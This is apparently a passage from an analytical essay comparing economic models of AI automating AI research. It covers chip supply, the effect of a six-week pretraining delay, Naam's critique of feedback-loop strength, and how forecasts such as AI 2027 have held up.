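| Model | Experiment compute | σ | r | Physical compute | Limits to software gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson (2023) | Part of the capital used in research | Adjustable | Adjustable | Grows through spending and better chips | Diminishing returns |
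| *GATE* | Not a separate input | 0.61 between tasks, in the value Tadepalli uses | Adjustable | Grows through investment | Diminishing returns, with limits on hardware and energy |
| Davidson and Houlden | Half the weight, fixed amount | 1 | 1.2, after allowing for fixed experiments | Fixed | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude |
| AI Futures Project | Multiplied by research taste | No single value | Depends on how fast taste improves | Grows | Ideas get harder to find |
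| Kwa | Combined with labour | 1 | Depends on the parameters chosen | Grows | Ideas get harder to find |

If the stock of chips stopped growing, only software could raise effective compute in Davidson's 2023 model. At the pace he assumed for software, about one doubling a year, an increase of four orders of magnitude would take 13 years instead of eight, before counting any help from AI. The effect on *GATE* would be even larger, because its main loop turns economic growth into new chips. Better software would still let the existing chips do more work, but the planner couldn't use the extra income to buy more chips.

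If the number of chips stopped growing, Davidson and Houlden's headline results wouldn't change, because they already assume it is fixed. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress would depend on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Kwa's forecast date for 99% automation would move beyond 2032, since the limit on chips would hold back both experiments and the training of better models.

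If the stock of chips keeps growing, progress is faster in every model, but by differing amounts. Suppose the company in Davidson and Houlden's model increases its stock of chips 2.5-fold a year and divides them between AI researchers and experiments as before. By the end of the first year, research is 1.7 times as fast as it would be with the same software and the original number of chips. The company can also train larger models. When r is high, though, most of the progress may happen before many new chips arrive.

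### Why a six-week delay costs only a few days

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

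Research continues when one training run is delayed. The company keeps its chips and existing AI systems, and the model assumes that better software keeps adding to effective compute. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it rises by 23% in six weeks. The January run therefore starts with better algorithms than the November run would have had, and the company recovers much of the lost time.

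The company does lose six weeks of help from the new model. If the model would have made research 6% faster, the loss is about two and a half days of progress. If it would have made research 50% faster, the loss is about two weeks at the new pace. The small estimate therefore suggests that one more model makes only a modest difference to the speed of research. A delay at Anthropic also has less effect on the date if another company might reach the dangerous capabilities first.

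Ord criticizes models that leave out generation time. If new abilities come mainly from large training runs, and each run must wait for the last, a smooth curve understates the effect of a delay. Stopping the experiments and the research agents for six weeks would be very different from postponing one run, because it would stop most of the work that produces better software.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

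Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. If the threshold is 1, as in Davidson and Houlden's version of r, his claim implies that the loop's strength is 0.1 to 0.2. Davidson and Houlden's median is 1.2, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which also allow for a fixed number of experiments, are between 0.32 and 0.63.

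Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens measure research labour, each doubling of labour produced about 7% more experiments.

But tokens measure only AI labour, and people did most of the work at the start. If AI did 1% of the work then, 124 times as much AI work would raise total labour only 2.2-fold. Each doubling of labour would then have produced 50% more experiments, consistent with a λ of 0.6. If AI did 10% of the work at the start, each doubling would have produced 13% more. The number of experiments may also have depended on the supply of chips, and AI may have made each experiment more useful. The OpenAI figures are good evidence that tokens are a poor measure of research output, but they don't show that the loop is five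 to ten times too weak.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is 33 times shorter than benchmarks suggest. Part of the gap comes from METR's use of generally skilled programmers to time its tasks, since a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Naam also points out that OpenAI's models completed only 86% of the shortest research tasks, those under 15 minutes, without human help. These results are a good reason to doubt that full automation is near, but they are weaker evidence about how strong the feedback loop would be afterwards.

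Naam's argument about large groups of agents bears more directly on that question. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents often solves problems faster, but the gains from adding more shrink rapidly on harder problems. If research speed rose only with the logarithm of the number of agents, adding copies couldn't make up for ideas getting steadily harder to find. Naam accepts that independent jobs can scale much better, and an AI company has many separate questions to investigate. It is still unclear how much of AI research consists of such jobs.

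Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. It also gives Naam's reply that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of its acceleration to growing spending and other inputs. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes a similar doubt, based on Anthropic's rapidly rising investment in compute. This explanation is compatible with METR's published finding if the extra spending went on experiments rather than training.

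A doubling of pace is consistent with Naam's argument. Each task that AI takes over speeds up research, even if the feedback loop would be too weak to keep research accelerating once AI had taken over every task.

The other argument, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving a famous open problem within a few years. Patel expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, working 50 times as fast would make software progress seven times as fast at first. It wouldn't change r, so Patel's figure supports a large initial speed-up but not a self-sustaining loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham consider many of the bottlenecks that might make acceleration fade, but they can't rule out a substantial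 acceleration.

### How the forecasts have done so far

In his 2023 model, Davidson expected the effective compute in the largest training run to grow about fivefold a year at first, but it has grown 11- to 22-fold a year, depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress. His best guess was that training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At these observed rates, training runs would reach that level between 2027 and 2029. His best-guess simulation put that milestone around 2036.

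*AI 2027* made more detailed predictions, with mixed results so far. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's finding at Anthropic puts the acceleration of AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. The scenario also predicted that AI would succeed at 80% of 11-hour tasks by July 2026. Naam applies an Epoch AI rule of thumb to capability scores and gets about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's research records for July give about 15 minutes. The scenario was roughly right about benchmarks, and apparently about the speed of research at one company, but far too optimistic about how long AI can do research without help.

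AI 2027's creators have changed their forecasts several times. In November 2025, Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that one of them had moved his dates later. His median for an automated coder was then late 2029, but the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. After METR's report, the group moved its dates earlier again. Zvi disagrees, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, with the group's view that AI able to do all AI research is more likely than not to arrive in 2027. Changing a forecast in response to new evidence is reasonable, but shifts of more than a year within a few months show that the evidence only weakly constrains the model.

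The other three models are harder to test. *GATE* produces a different path for each set of assumptions, and Davidson and Houlden's main forecast begins with AI that doesn't exist yet. One part of their model can be compared with events. It calculates the speedup in software progress as the square root of the gain in individual productivity, so Kwa's estimate that AI makes Anthropic's researchers 2.8 times as productive implies software progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's figures imply about 2.1 times as fast, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration and software previously supplied 46% of progress. The two results are close, given the uncertainty in both.

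Kwa's own forecast dates from February 2026, so there has been little time to compare it with events. Labour per researcher would have to double about every 14 months to rise from 2.8 times in 2026 to 100 times by 2032, the level that 99% automation implies.
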